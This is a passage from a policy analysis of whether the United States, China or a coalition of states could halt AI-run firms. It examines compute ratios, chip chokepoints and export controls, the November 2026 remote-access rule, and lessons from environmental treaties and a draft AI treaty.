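They also judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so an American push to get there first could provoke China into racing too. But China could still want AI-run firms for the steel, robots and exports they would produce, even if it cares little about who builds the first superintelligence.

### Forethought's case that the United States can slow down

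In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an October 2026 analysis for Forethought, Avi Parrack argues that the US could slow its AI research without losing its advantage over China. Parrack defines "pacing" as running research below its maximum speed, for instance by limiting the computing power that laboratories use for it, "while continuing to deploy AI". The US lead in research is only a few months, but the country has about nine times as much computing power as China. Parrack considers that the real advantage and thinks China would need years to close the gap.

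More compute lets a laboratory run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, but it does not speed up research in proportion. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one would do research about 1.9 times as fast if their AI were equally good. The American laboratory could give up some of that speed to work on safety and still keep pace.

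Compute also limits how much AI a country can use, as Lennart Heim pointed out in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). Even if Chinese models were as good as American ones, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers. The ratio could be higher if China concentrated on research. If China had 1 unit of compute and put half into research, it would have 0.5 left for everything else. If an American laboratory also put 0.5 units into research, the United States would have 8.5 of its 9 units left, or 17 times as much as China.

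Parrack also suggests that pacing might not slow progress much. OpenAI lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, some of which a steadier pace might have avoided. Slower research would also give laboratories time to protect their models from theft, which could quickly erase any lead.

In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution puts the ratio of American to Chinese compute at roughly seven to one and the American lead in models at six to nine months. RAND's figures from 2025, which give the United States 77 per cent of the world's compute and China 12 per cent, imply a ratio of a little over six to one. Parrack's argument would hold at either ratio.

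Parrack also considers a more serious objection, that China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that national totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one laboratory to match the best American ones. It estimated that China could do this at the scale of the leading training runs at the time, about 100,000 chips, and possibly at several times that scale, but that a frontier model might need millions by 2030. Pooling could affect who builds the best model, but it would not give China more AI workers.

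Parrack's case supports a development pause but not a halt. It works because America keeps using its AI throughout a pause, and its nine-to-one compute advantage over China matters because those chips run AI workers in businesses and the armed forces. A halt would close many of those businesses. If AI-run firms had been using two thirds of America's compute and it then stood idle, the country would have 3 units in use to China's 1. If they had been using nine tenths, it would have 0.9, less than China.

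Those figures are probably too pessimistic, since companies with human managers could rent some of the idle chips. But people would again have to supervise the work, and the number of available supervisors would limit how much could be done. The United States could also switch the idle chips back on in an emergency, though they would age and fall behind newer ones. If the halt came early, when AI-run firms used a few per cent of the country's compute, nearly all of the advantage would remain.

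### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In *2028*, published in May 2026, Anthropic was less willing to give up a lead in research. The paper describes two possible futures. In one, the United States tightens its controls on chips and stops Chinese companies from copying American models, and by 2028 American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead. Democracies then have time to set the rules for AI, and most of the world economy runs on American systems. In the other, the United States leaves the loopholes open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China puts them to use in its economy and armed forces faster than its rivals do, and sells cheap AI abroad.

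Both analyses treat compute as the main source of the American advantage. Parrack would give up some of that advantage to proceed more carefully, while Anthropic wanted to turn it into a longer lead. Anthropic sells American AI and benefits when its Chinese competitors lack chips, so it had a commercial interest in the policies it recommended. Amodei called for a slowdown four months later.

The *2028* scenarios are a stronger argument against a halt than against a pause. Anthropic lists four areas of competition: how intelligent a country's models are, how well it uses them at home, how widely it sells them abroad, and whether it stays politically stable through the change. It ranks intelligence first, but shares Alexander's worry that a country with slightly worse models could come out ahead by adopting them faster. On this view, *D* would be large even if American research never slowed.

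Anthropic also argues that a clear lead makes safety easier, because companies in a close race feel pressure to release products early and governments hesitate to regulate them. Armstrong and colleagues support this with a model in which, when every team knows the others' capabilities, the winner takes more precautions the further ahead it is of the next best team. But a halt uses up that lead, and a state that halted until its rival had almost caught up would restart in a close race, where the danger is greatest.

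According to Anthropic, a large American lead would also make talks with China on safety more productive. But the law professor Peter Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. The two-state game omits this problem because it gives both states 0 when they halt together. If one state has a large AI-run economy and the other a small one, the leader loses more output in a joint halt, but an agreement that only stopped expansion would preserve its lead. The state behind might then prefer to keep building even if it would have joined a halt between equals, as in the situation that Roussel and colleagues call subversion.

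## Whether control of AI chips could enforce a halt

A state that expected a rival to refuse a halt could try to slow it by cutting off the chips that the rival's AI-run firms need to expand. Only a few firms in a few countries can make advanced AI chips, whereas anyone can copy published model weights, and most large countries have their own steel, electricity and engineers. Chips are therefore the best candidate for a compute chokepoint, a stage of the supply chain controlled by so few firms or states that they can deny others access.

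### Why chips are easier to control than software

The usual reasons come from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024), which lists four properties that make compute governable. Large clusters are easy to detect, since one with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling. Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can stop others from using it. Officials can count chips and look up how fast each one runs. So few companies make chips that a government can restrict the whole supply at a few points.

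Software is much harder to control than chips because it is easy to copy. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, and failed.

These properties help most with a pause on development, because training a leading model takes a huge cluster. Running a trained model takes far fewer chips. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy needs perhaps a few dozen, and they expect control of compute to work less well on small deployments, especially once a model's weights are public. Finding a data centre also doesn't reveal what its customers are doing there, unless the operator reports it.

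This weakness matters because a halt would target firms that run AI. Renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips cost $7.19 an hour in late November, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At that price, 36 of them cost about $2.3 million a year. If 36 chips were enough to manage a steelworks with yearly sales of $1 billion, the owner could pay ten times as much and still spend only 2.3 per cent of sales on chips. A shortage would do far more harm to an AI-run software company, whose whole output comes from chips, or to a network of AI-run firms that used millions of AI workers and robots.

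### Who makes AI chips

Engineers design AI chips with specialised software. A factory then prints the design onto silicon wafers with lithography machines, which project patterns of light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data.

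| Stage | Who holds it | Latest figures |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | The only maker |
| Chipmaking tools in general | American, Japanese and Dutch firms | Foreign firms have about 75% of the Chinese market |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), then Samsung (South Korea) | TSMC's most advanced capacity is over 11 times the 7-nanometre capacity of China's Huawei and SMIC |
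| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | About 85% for the two Korean firms, 15% for Micron |
| Design | Nvidia and other American firms | Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips in 2023 |

The figures for tools, fabrication and memory are from *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a report by the research firm Rhodium Group. The design figure, from Sastry and colleagues, is out of date because Google and Amazon now design many of their own chips, but those companies are American too.

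No state controls every stage of chip production, but the United States can restrict production abroad through its "foreign direct product rule", which applies American export law to goods made in other countries with American technology. It has used such rules to cut Chinese chip designers off from TSMC. A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would force the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from servicing controlled chipmaking machines in Chinese factories. Without maintenance and spare parts, the machines would gradually fail.

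China holds chokepoints of its own, including the magnets, tungsten and molybdenum that go into chipmaking equipment. Reva Goujon and colleagues expect it to keep this leverage until at least the end of the decade, because a rare-earth mine outside China takes about eight years to open. So trying to cut off China's chip supply could also reduce the supply to everyone else.

### Denying new chips, denying rented chips and switching chips off

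Control of compute can mean three different powers, and a state may have one without the others.

A state can deny a rival new chips. This limits how fast the rival's AI-run economy can grow but doesn't remove the chips it already has. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in *Why America Wins* that export controls make compute about 60 per cent more expensive for Chinese companies, so the same budget buys about 62 per cent as much.

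It can also deny the rival rented computing by telling data-centre owners whom they may serve. This works much faster, because an owner can close an account within minutes. But the chips keep running, because the owner will look for another customer.

The most useful power for enforcing a halt would be the ability to switch off chips already installed. A state can do this on its own territory by cutting the electricity, but abroad it has to rely on the operator to obey. An American company with a data centre in Johor would probably obey an order from the US government, but a Chinese company in Shanghai would not. Engineers could design chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new licence code, but the millions of chips already sold would lack this feature, and foreign buyers would avoid chips that had it if they could. In 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over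 suspected backdoors in one of its chips, and Nvidia replied that its chips had no kill switches.

Export controls give the United States the first power and part of the second, but no state can switch off the chips in a hostile country.

### How long installed chips would last

If a hold-out state lost access to all new chips, its AI-run firms would still have the old ones. Companies usually write off servers over about six years, though the chips may last longer. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, faulty chips interrupted the work 148 times in 54 days, and faults in their memory another 72 times. If every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 9 per cent of them a year and still had half of them working after seven years. Many faults need only a restart, and an owner with no replacements could run the chips more gently.

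The age of the stock also matters. Suppose that every chip lasts exactly six years. If the country had bought the same number each year, half would have stopped working three years after the cut-off. If its purchases had been growing by 50 per cent a year, most of its chips would be fairly new, and 77 per cent would still work at that point.

Better software could make up for the losses. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, reports that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. That figure is for training, so the last column below assumes that the efficiency of running AI improves a third as fast, doubling every two years.

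| Years after the cut-off | Chips left, if purchases had been flat | Chips left, if purchases had grown by 50% a year | Work those growing purchases could still do with better software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 95% | 135% |
| 3 | 50% | 77% | 218% |
| 5 | 17% | 37% | 207% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

*Work is a share of what the full stock did on the day of the cut-off.*

So an AI-run economy would probably keep going for five years or more after a complete cut-off. The cut-off would still do the hold-out a lot of harm, because its stock of chips would otherwise have been 3.4 times as large after three years, with purchases growing by 50 per cent a year.

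AI-run firms could also take chips from other users. If they had a fifth of the country's chips at the cut-off, they could grow fivefold without any new ones, which would take four years at 50 per cent growth a year. A cut-off therefore restrains expansion but leaves existing operations alone, so it is more like Singapore's limit on new data centres than China's ban on Bitcoin mining.

### How the controls have leaked

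The calculation assumes that no chips get through, but American controls have leaked in several ways since they began in 2022.

Some companies buy chips legally in a third country and pass them on. In 2025, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips, according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* refers readers to an investigation of related sales to China worth more than $7 billion. At Bernstein's price for a rack, that sum would buy roughly 150,000 chips.

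Better enforcement would cost little compared with the value of the chips. The AI Futures Project puts the yearly budget of the US agency that enforces the controls at $200 million, and cites a proposal to improve enforcement for another $57 million.

The US government has also allowed some sales. In January 2026 it published conditions in the Federal Register for licensed sales of certain chips to China. A seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to American users. A government trying to deprive a rival's AI-run firms of chips could end such sales, but the US decision to allow them shows that a government's priorities can change.

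Chinese companies have also rented chips in other countries, which was legal. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that American officials concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that letting someone use a computer remotely was not an export. The controls therefore did not stop a data centre in Malaysia from renting Nvidia chips to a company that could not import them. The Business Times, citing The New York Times, reports that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in Johor for the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

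### China's own chips

Chinese production is harder to stop because the factories are already in China. SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, and Huawei have built some capacity to make 7-nanometre chips, a generation that TSMC passed long ago. Goujon and colleagues estimate that this capacity could produce enough processors for about 1.2 million of Huawei's Ascend chips in 2027, if few of the processors on each wafer work and Ascend gets a quarter of the capacity. If half the processors work and Ascend gets half the capacity, the figure is over 6 million.

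Nvidia shipped 6 million of its Blackwell chips in the year to the third quarter of 2025. By published specifications, Huawei's 910C has about a third of a Blackwell's computing power. On that basis, China's AI chip output in 2027 would equal the computing power of 0.4 to 2 million Blackwells, or 7 to 33 per cent of Nvidia's shipments two years earlier.

Even that may be too high, because China also has to supply the chips' memory. The United States has banned sales of HBM to China, and Chinese companies have limited stockpiles. ChangXin Memory Technologies, China's main maker of working memory, aimed to begin mass production of one type of HBM in 2026, but Goujon and colleagues consider its plans unproven. The company is two to three years behind the leaders in ordinary memory.

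Goujon and colleagues estimate that by 2030 China will have enough electricity to run 280 gigawatts of data centres that use American chips. Huawei's system uses 2.5 times as much energy for the same computing power, but with it China could still match the computing power of about 110 gigawatts of those data centres. Because electricity is not the constraint, chips are a better target than anything else China's AI-run firms would need.

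### More efficient models

Rivals can also get more out of the chips they have. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a developer with a ninth of the leader's compute could match the leader's current best model in about 25 months without new chips. Copying is faster. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model a little more than four months after OpenAI's o1, and it performed about as well. DeepSeek probably used some of OpenAI's know-how, perhaps through "distillation", which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one.

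On 23 November the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. According to The Business Times, the company says a new design lets the model match others with 2 to 3 trillion. If that is right, the same chips could run several times as many copies of a model this capable.

Janet Egan, who wrote the 2025 report, nevertheless thinks compute remains decisive, because a country with more of it can also use the more efficient methods. DeepSeek's chief executive has said the company's main problem is the chip bans, not money. But an AI-run firm needs only a model good enough to run its business, and each year that takes fewer chips.

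### The American rule of November 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced a rule to restrict remote access to AI chips on 15 November 2026 (BIS, 2026). The bureau filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule took effect when the government published it on 19 November. Data centres that already served the customers it covers have 90 days from then, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

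The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows that the site will provide "significant" computing to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. It also applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries, so it covers the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company. Chips already abroad are covered too if their owner later uses them this way, whoever first exported them. Owners who continue without a licence risk losing access to future chips. This threat gives the United States some influence over installed chips that it cannot switch off.

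"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. That is about 760 H100s, or roughly four racks of 72 newer chips each. Sites that share work over a network count as one data centre.

A separate part of the rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government thinks chips are likely to be diverted. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports. The rule also exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. Stan reports that a country that tolerates evasion could face import restrictions.

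A state could adapt this rule to enforce a halt, but it would have to change the test. The present test is where a customer has its headquarters and who ultimately owns it. An AI-run firm can change its legal home with some paperwork, and Bayern's pair of companies that own each other has no ultimate parent. The test would instead have to be who makes the customer's decisions, which a data-centre owner may not know. The threshold is also too high to catch a small consultancy that needs only a few racks, and several such firms could stay below it by using separate sites.

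### What the rule is expected to do to Chinese developers

Unnamed sources told The Business Times that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. Z.ai had planned to release its larger GLM-5.5 model in November, but one source said the new rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* attributes the pressure to both the government and American AI companies.

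The two are hard to separate. Z.ai was already late when the rule took effect, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had got better at preventing distillation. Moonshot's estimate also assumes a complete loss of overseas access, but the rule allows licences and does not restrict smaller amounts of computing.

Data centres in Asia began looking for American tenants to replace Chinese ones, and the rental price of a B300 fell by 7 per cent between the end of October and late November. The rule may have contributed to this. If so, it made computing slightly cheaper for everyone it did not cover. If a state tried to enforce a halt by barring one group of AI-run firms from renting chips, it could similarly make computing cheaper for AI-run firms elsewhere, unless data centres everywhere had to refuse them.

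### The lag behind the best models

Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, and DeepSeek estimates that it is three to six months behind the best models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, writes that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months as the restrictions tighten.

Slower releases would increase the lag even if the quality of each release stayed the same. A model that is three months behind when it comes out is nine months behind six months later, just before its successor arrives. If the successor takes a year, the lag reaches 15 months. China as a whole would fall behind by less, because its developers release models at different times.

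The lag matters to a halt mainly because it sets the deadline. Suppose a closed American model became good enough in January to run a steel company without people. Its developer could still withdraw it, but with a lag of three months, anyone could download a model of similar ability in April, and no government could recall the copies. A lag of nine months would give governments until October to act.

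The controls have done much more to limit the number of chips in China than the quality of its models. Goujon and colleagues found that American companies spent five times as much as Chinese ones on data centres in 2022 and 2023 and ten times as much in 2025, while the gap between their models narrowed. China could therefore have AI good enough to run firms but too few chips to run a great many firms.

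### Whether controls speed up a rival's chip industry

Critics argue that the controls give China a reason to build its own chip industry, and that the chokepoint will then disappear. Some evidence fits this. Since the second quarter of 2024, sales in China by the five leading foreign toolmakers have fallen by about 3 per cent a year, while those of the top five Chinese toolmakers have grown by 36 per cent a year. The Chinese government has set up a $47.5 billion fund for the industry. Egan warns that heavy restrictions could also push American allies to look for other suppliers.

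But China was trying to become self-sufficient long before the 2022 controls, as some commentators cited by Sastry and colleagues point out. It is unclear how much of the recent growth the controls caused.

The timing of chip controls matters for a halt. Suppose a rival state imports 100 units of chips a year and makes 20. Without controls, its own production grows by 30 per cent a year. Controls cut its imports to 20 units a year but make its production grow by 50 per cent a year. After five years the halting state cuts off all imports, and the rival's production then grows by 50 per cent a year whether or not there were controls earlier.

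| | Controls from the start | No controls until the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Chips imported over five years | 100 | 500 |
| Chips made at home over five years | 396 | 235 |
| Total on the day of the halt | 496 | 735 |
| Made in the first two years of the halt | 570 | 278 |
| Total after two years | About 1,065 | About 1,015 |

On these numbers, early controls leave the rival with a third fewer chips on the day of the halt, but it catches up within two years. Early controls would therefore help with a halt that came soon or did not need to last, but would make a long halt harder.

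The result changes if the state also controls chipmaking tools. A ban on chips gives Chinese factories more customers, but a ban on tools and servicing limits what they can make. If the tool controls kept production growth at 30 per cent, the rival would have only 335 units on the day of the halt and would make fewer from then on. The objection is therefore stronger against controls on chips alone. SMIC's difficulty in getting beyond 7 nanometres suggests that tool controls work, though Chinese toolmakers are catching up in everything except lithography.

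### Whether controls make a joint halt harder to agree

If a state has used chip controls to win a race, its rivals may not believe its offer to stop racing. BIS presents the November rule as protection for sensitive American technology. Egan writes that American leadership can "crowd out China's expanding sphere of technology influence", and the AI Futures Project says that enforcement could decide between "total American domination of the future" and total Chinese domination. Neither Egan nor the project speaks for the government, but a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that an American proposal for a halt was meant to preserve the American lead.

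The AI Futures Project would prefer the United States and China to stop racing and agree on a framework for developing AI responsibly. It argues that a US administration that wants good relations with China should use them to negotiate a treaty, and one that doesn't should enforce the chip controls properly.

Controls could also help bring about a joint halt, because they reduce what a rival gains by running alone. In the earlier game, a state that put the risks at 5 and 8 per cent became willing to join a halt once that gain fell below 5. But if controls cut the gain from 10 to 4, the state should still halt only if it thinks its rival is more than 92 per cent likely to halt too.

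Chip controls could thus make a joint halt worthwhile to a sceptical state while making it less likely to trust the other side. They might damage trust less if the state imposing them offers to lift them in return for a halt than if it has called them permanent. The January 2026 conditions for sales suggest that the United States is willing to bargain over chips. However, lifting the controls would give the rival more chips to use if it broke the agreement, unless inspectors could check how it used them.

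### Who could use the chokepoint, and for how long

Control of chips would make the most difference against small countries that wanted to host AI-run firms. They have no advanced chip industry, and many of the chips they would need have not arrived yet. If the United States and its allies refused to supply such a host, it would have to turn to China, which is short of chips itself and whose chips use 2.5 times as much power. Under a real embargo, Johor could not have grown as it did. This weakens the claim that one willing host is enough to defeat a halt, at least for firms that need a lot of computing. A small AI-run consultancy could still find the few server racks it needed.

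The United States could slow the growth of an AI-run economy in China but could not shut it down. If American chips stood idle during a halt, China would need about nine times its current compute to match what the United States had been using. That would take a little over three years if China's compute doubled every year, about five and a half years if it grew by 50 per cent a year, and almost ten years at 25 per cent. Tighter controls on memory and servicing could push China's growth towards the slower rates. The AI Futures Project expects China to produce large numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stays weak, and thinks strong enforcement could delay its independence until the late 2030s.

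Those years would be useful for negotiating or making the firms safer. But China could have a large AI-run economy long before it matched American compute, especially one based on factories that need few chips.

A state other than the United States would find the chokepoint much harder to use. The Dutch government could stop ASML from selling or servicing its machines, but ASML depends on American parts. Taiwan and South Korea could withhold processors and memory, but both rely on American military protection and would be unlikely to try if the United States were the state that refused to halt. The United States would also start with most of the world's installed AI chips, enough to keep its AI-run firms going for years after the last delivery.

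## Whether a group of states could make a halt hold

The United States could slow the growth of AI-run firms in China but could not shut them down, and no other country could even slow American ones. A halt covering both countries would need both governments to agree to it and to keep preferring it to leaving. Economists call such a treaty a self-enforcing agreement, because each member gains by keeping to it even though no higher authority forces it to. Most of what they know about these agreements comes from environmental treaties.

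### When the least willing state decides the result

In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined a round, low-lying island where each citizen builds a stretch of the sea wall. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so everyone's protection depends on whoever builds least. Hirshleifer called this a "weakest-link" public good. *Why Cooperate?* (2007), by the economist Scott Barrett, gives the eradication of smallpox as a real example. No country could safely stop vaccinating until the last one, Somalia, got rid of the disease in 1977. But every government wanted smallpox gone, and rich countries could pay for vaccination in countries that couldn't afford it, whereas the weakest link in a halt would more likely be a rich country that didn't want to join.

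If an AI-run economy in any one country could cause a catastrophe everywhere, as in Critch's story, a halt is a weakest-link good, meaning that a single hold-out can defeat it. If the harm instead rises with the world total, as it does with carbon dioxide, every closure helps a little. But the remaining activity can eventually grow enough to replace what the halt removed. How soon depends on the hold-out's size and growth rate. A hold-out with 1 per cent of the world's AI-run activity would need more than 11 years to restore the old total at 50 per cent growth a year, and about 48 years if a chip embargo held its growth to 10 per cent.

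Whether a halt holds depends on the least willing of the few states that have enough chips, electricity and industry to keep a large AI-run sector growing. A state that refuses to join but has hardly any chips may therefore not matter, or not for decades.

### Why such agreements tend to be small or shallow

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Barrett worked out how many countries would stay in an agreement. A simple version of his model has ten identical countries. Each unit of effort a country makes is worth 1 to every country, and a country's cost is half the square of its own effort. A country acting alone makes an effort of 1. Members of an agreement each make an effort equal to the number of members, because that is best for them as a group.

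| Members | Effort by each member | Score of a member | Its score if it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 81.5 |

If all ten countries join, each scores 50, compared with 9.5 if there is no agreement. But a country that leaves saves 49.5 in costs and loses only 18 in benefits, because the other nine reduce their contributions only from 10 units each to 9. They could threaten to abandon the agreement if anyone left, but nobody would believe them because that would hurt them too. Countries keep leaving until three members remain, and those three are barely better off than with no agreement.

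An agreement can keep more members if it requires less of them. If the others carry on unchanged when one country leaves, a country that had promised an effort of 10 gains 40.5 by leaving, while one that had promised 1.2 gains only 0.02, and concern for its reputation might be enough to keep it in. Barrett found that, in general, many countries will join and stay mainly when there is little to gain from cooperating.

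The result is different for a weakest-link good, where every country's benefit depends on the lowest effort any of them makes. If the benefit were ten times that lowest effort, a country that cut its effort from 10 to 1 would lower its own score from 50 to 9.5, so no country would leave. This is the assurance game again, with ten players. A halt would therefore be easier to keep than a climate treaty if it were a weakest-link good and every state that mattered believed in the danger.

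### The Montreal Protocol's trade limits

The best-known exception to Barrett's pessimism is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations has now joined it, and production of the chemicals has fallen by about 99 per cent.

The Montreal Protocol bars members from trading the controlled chemicals with countries that stay out, and from importing products from them that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators. It took effect only after at least eleven states with two thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so a large market was closed to outsiders from the first day. Countries that stayed out lost more trade with each new member. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett argues that these restrictions made joining the best choice for the remaining countries once enough others were in, and that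 members rarely had to impose them.

Trade limits were only part of why the Montreal Protocol worked. In 1990 its members set up a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs, and China joined in 1991, followed by India in 1992. The protocol also gave developing countries ten more years to comply. The United States, the largest consumer of the ozone-depleting chemicals, had good reason to act whatever others did. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it more than $1 trillion in benefits, even if no other country took part.

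A government that feared AI-run firms enough might see a halt in the same way, but enforcing one through trade would be harder. The negotiators also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with them. In 1993 the members decided that this was not feasible because customs officers could find no trace of the chemicals in the goods. Steel from an AI-run mill would likewise carry no trace of the AI. A state trying to enforce a halt could avoid this problem by restricting all trade with a hold-out, but at a much higher cost to itself.

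### Nordhaus's climate clubs

William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change, studied that broader penalty in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of a club agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members, whatever its carbon content. Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and calculated which would join.

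No club formed without a tariff. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of about 2 per cent brought in nearly all the regions. At $50, that took a tariff of roughly 5 per cent. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff, the highest Nordhaus tried, did not bring in all the regions. A threat to impose a tariff is more believable than a threat to give up on climate action, because a modest tariff can benefit the country that charges it.

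These tariffs are small because a modest carbon price costs a country little, but a halt would cost more. Suppose a country's exports to club members are worth 15 per cent of its output and its exporters bear the whole tariff. A 3 per cent tariff then costs it 0.45 per cent of output. If joining a halt would cost it 5 per cent, the tariff would have to be over 33 per cent. If the cost of joining grew by 50 per cent a year along with the AI-run firms, the tariff would have to exceed 100 per cent within three years. A club formed while AI-run firms were still a small part of the economy could use a much lower tariff.

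Nordhaus also left out retaliation. A small country can do little about a tariff, but the United States and China can impose tariffs in return, and China can also withhold the magnets and metals that chipmakers need.

### A carbon price for ships

A large hold-out can delay an agreement among other states, as happened in 2025 at the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping. In April its members approved a draft framework with a global standard for ships' fuel and a charge on emissions above it. Before they met in October to adopt the framework, the US government threatened countries that supported it with port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions on their officials. The members then voted by 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year.

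They did not adopt it in 2026 either. The latest talks ended on 4 December without a deal. MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026) reports that the United States and Saudi Arabia strongly opposed any mandatory charge, while the European Union and some Pacific states supported one. The United States proposed a voluntary reward scheme instead. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the members did agree on an outline for a new text, which weakens the earlier measures. Negotiations on the text continue in April. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) explains that, under the outline, the rules would enter into force in 2029, two years later than planned, and ships would first have to comply in 2030.

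The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to hold a vote. He said members were looking for a compromise, and that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could complicate later work on guidelines and verification. Most countries had backed the core of the design, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026).

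This reverses Nordhaus's club, because a hold-out threatened to punish those who joined. The United States had already won its companies an exemption from the global minimum tax in a similar way. A country would also give up much more by closing its AI-run firms than by accepting a charge on ships' fuel. But the case shows how much depends on which side the largest economy takes, and if the United States were the frightened country, it could make the same threats in support of a halt. Others can also still act when a treaty is blocked. The EU has charged ships for some of their emissions on voyages to and from its ports since 2024.

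### Draft treaties for AI

Several groups have drafted treaties for AI. An early one, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The most detailed is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the full text with commentary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods.

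The United States and China would form an executive council, with decisions by consensus, and each could veto the decisions of a technical body that ran the inspections. The draft limits training by the number of calculations it takes:

- Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ calculations would be illegal. DeepSeek's R1 took about four times that.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the work in writing, at the site, before it began.
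- Below 10²², anyone could train a model without permission.
- Further training of models that already exist would have a limit of 10²³.

To make these limits enforceable, states would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to a declared site that inspectors could visit, and do so within 120 days. They would update their lists of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Sixteen H100s take about a week to do 10²² calculations, so an illegal run of 10²⁴ calculations on an undeclared cluster of that size would take nearly two years.

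The draft also restricts research. Aaron Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, without limits on research, inspectors who began by monitoring clusters of 16 chips would have to monitor single chips within three years, and eventually home computers.

States outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If one tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means. Scher and colleagues accept that no government has the political will for this yet. They suggest starting with transparency and measures to build trust.

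The halt that Scher and colleagues propose is a pause in development. It aims to preserve "access to current, safe AI applications", so someone who already had a model good enough to manage a steelworks could go on using it. They argue that a limit on training is enough only if states impose it before anyone has trained a dangerous system. After that, states would also have to control how people run AI, which would take more invasive measures. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the draft's limit, and many had published the weights.

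Even so, the draft would put in place much of what governments would need for a halt. A firm that ran on 36 chips, like the steelworks in the earlier example, would have to keep them at a declared site, so governments would know where the chips were and could cut the power if they later agreed to. The American rule of November 2026 would not require a declared site for so few chips, because its threshold is about 760 H100s. The draft's requirement would not apply to an AI-run shop that needed fewer than 16 chips.

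### Which states a minimal group would need

Scher and colleagues say that a pause must cover all countries to work. They think a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by the United States and China without enforcement elsewhere might gain a couple of years.

RAND's 2025 estimate of where the world's compute is located provides a rough comparison for a halt. The table assumes that AI-run activity is proportional to compute, that no firm relocates, and that activity outside the group grows by 50 per cent a year.

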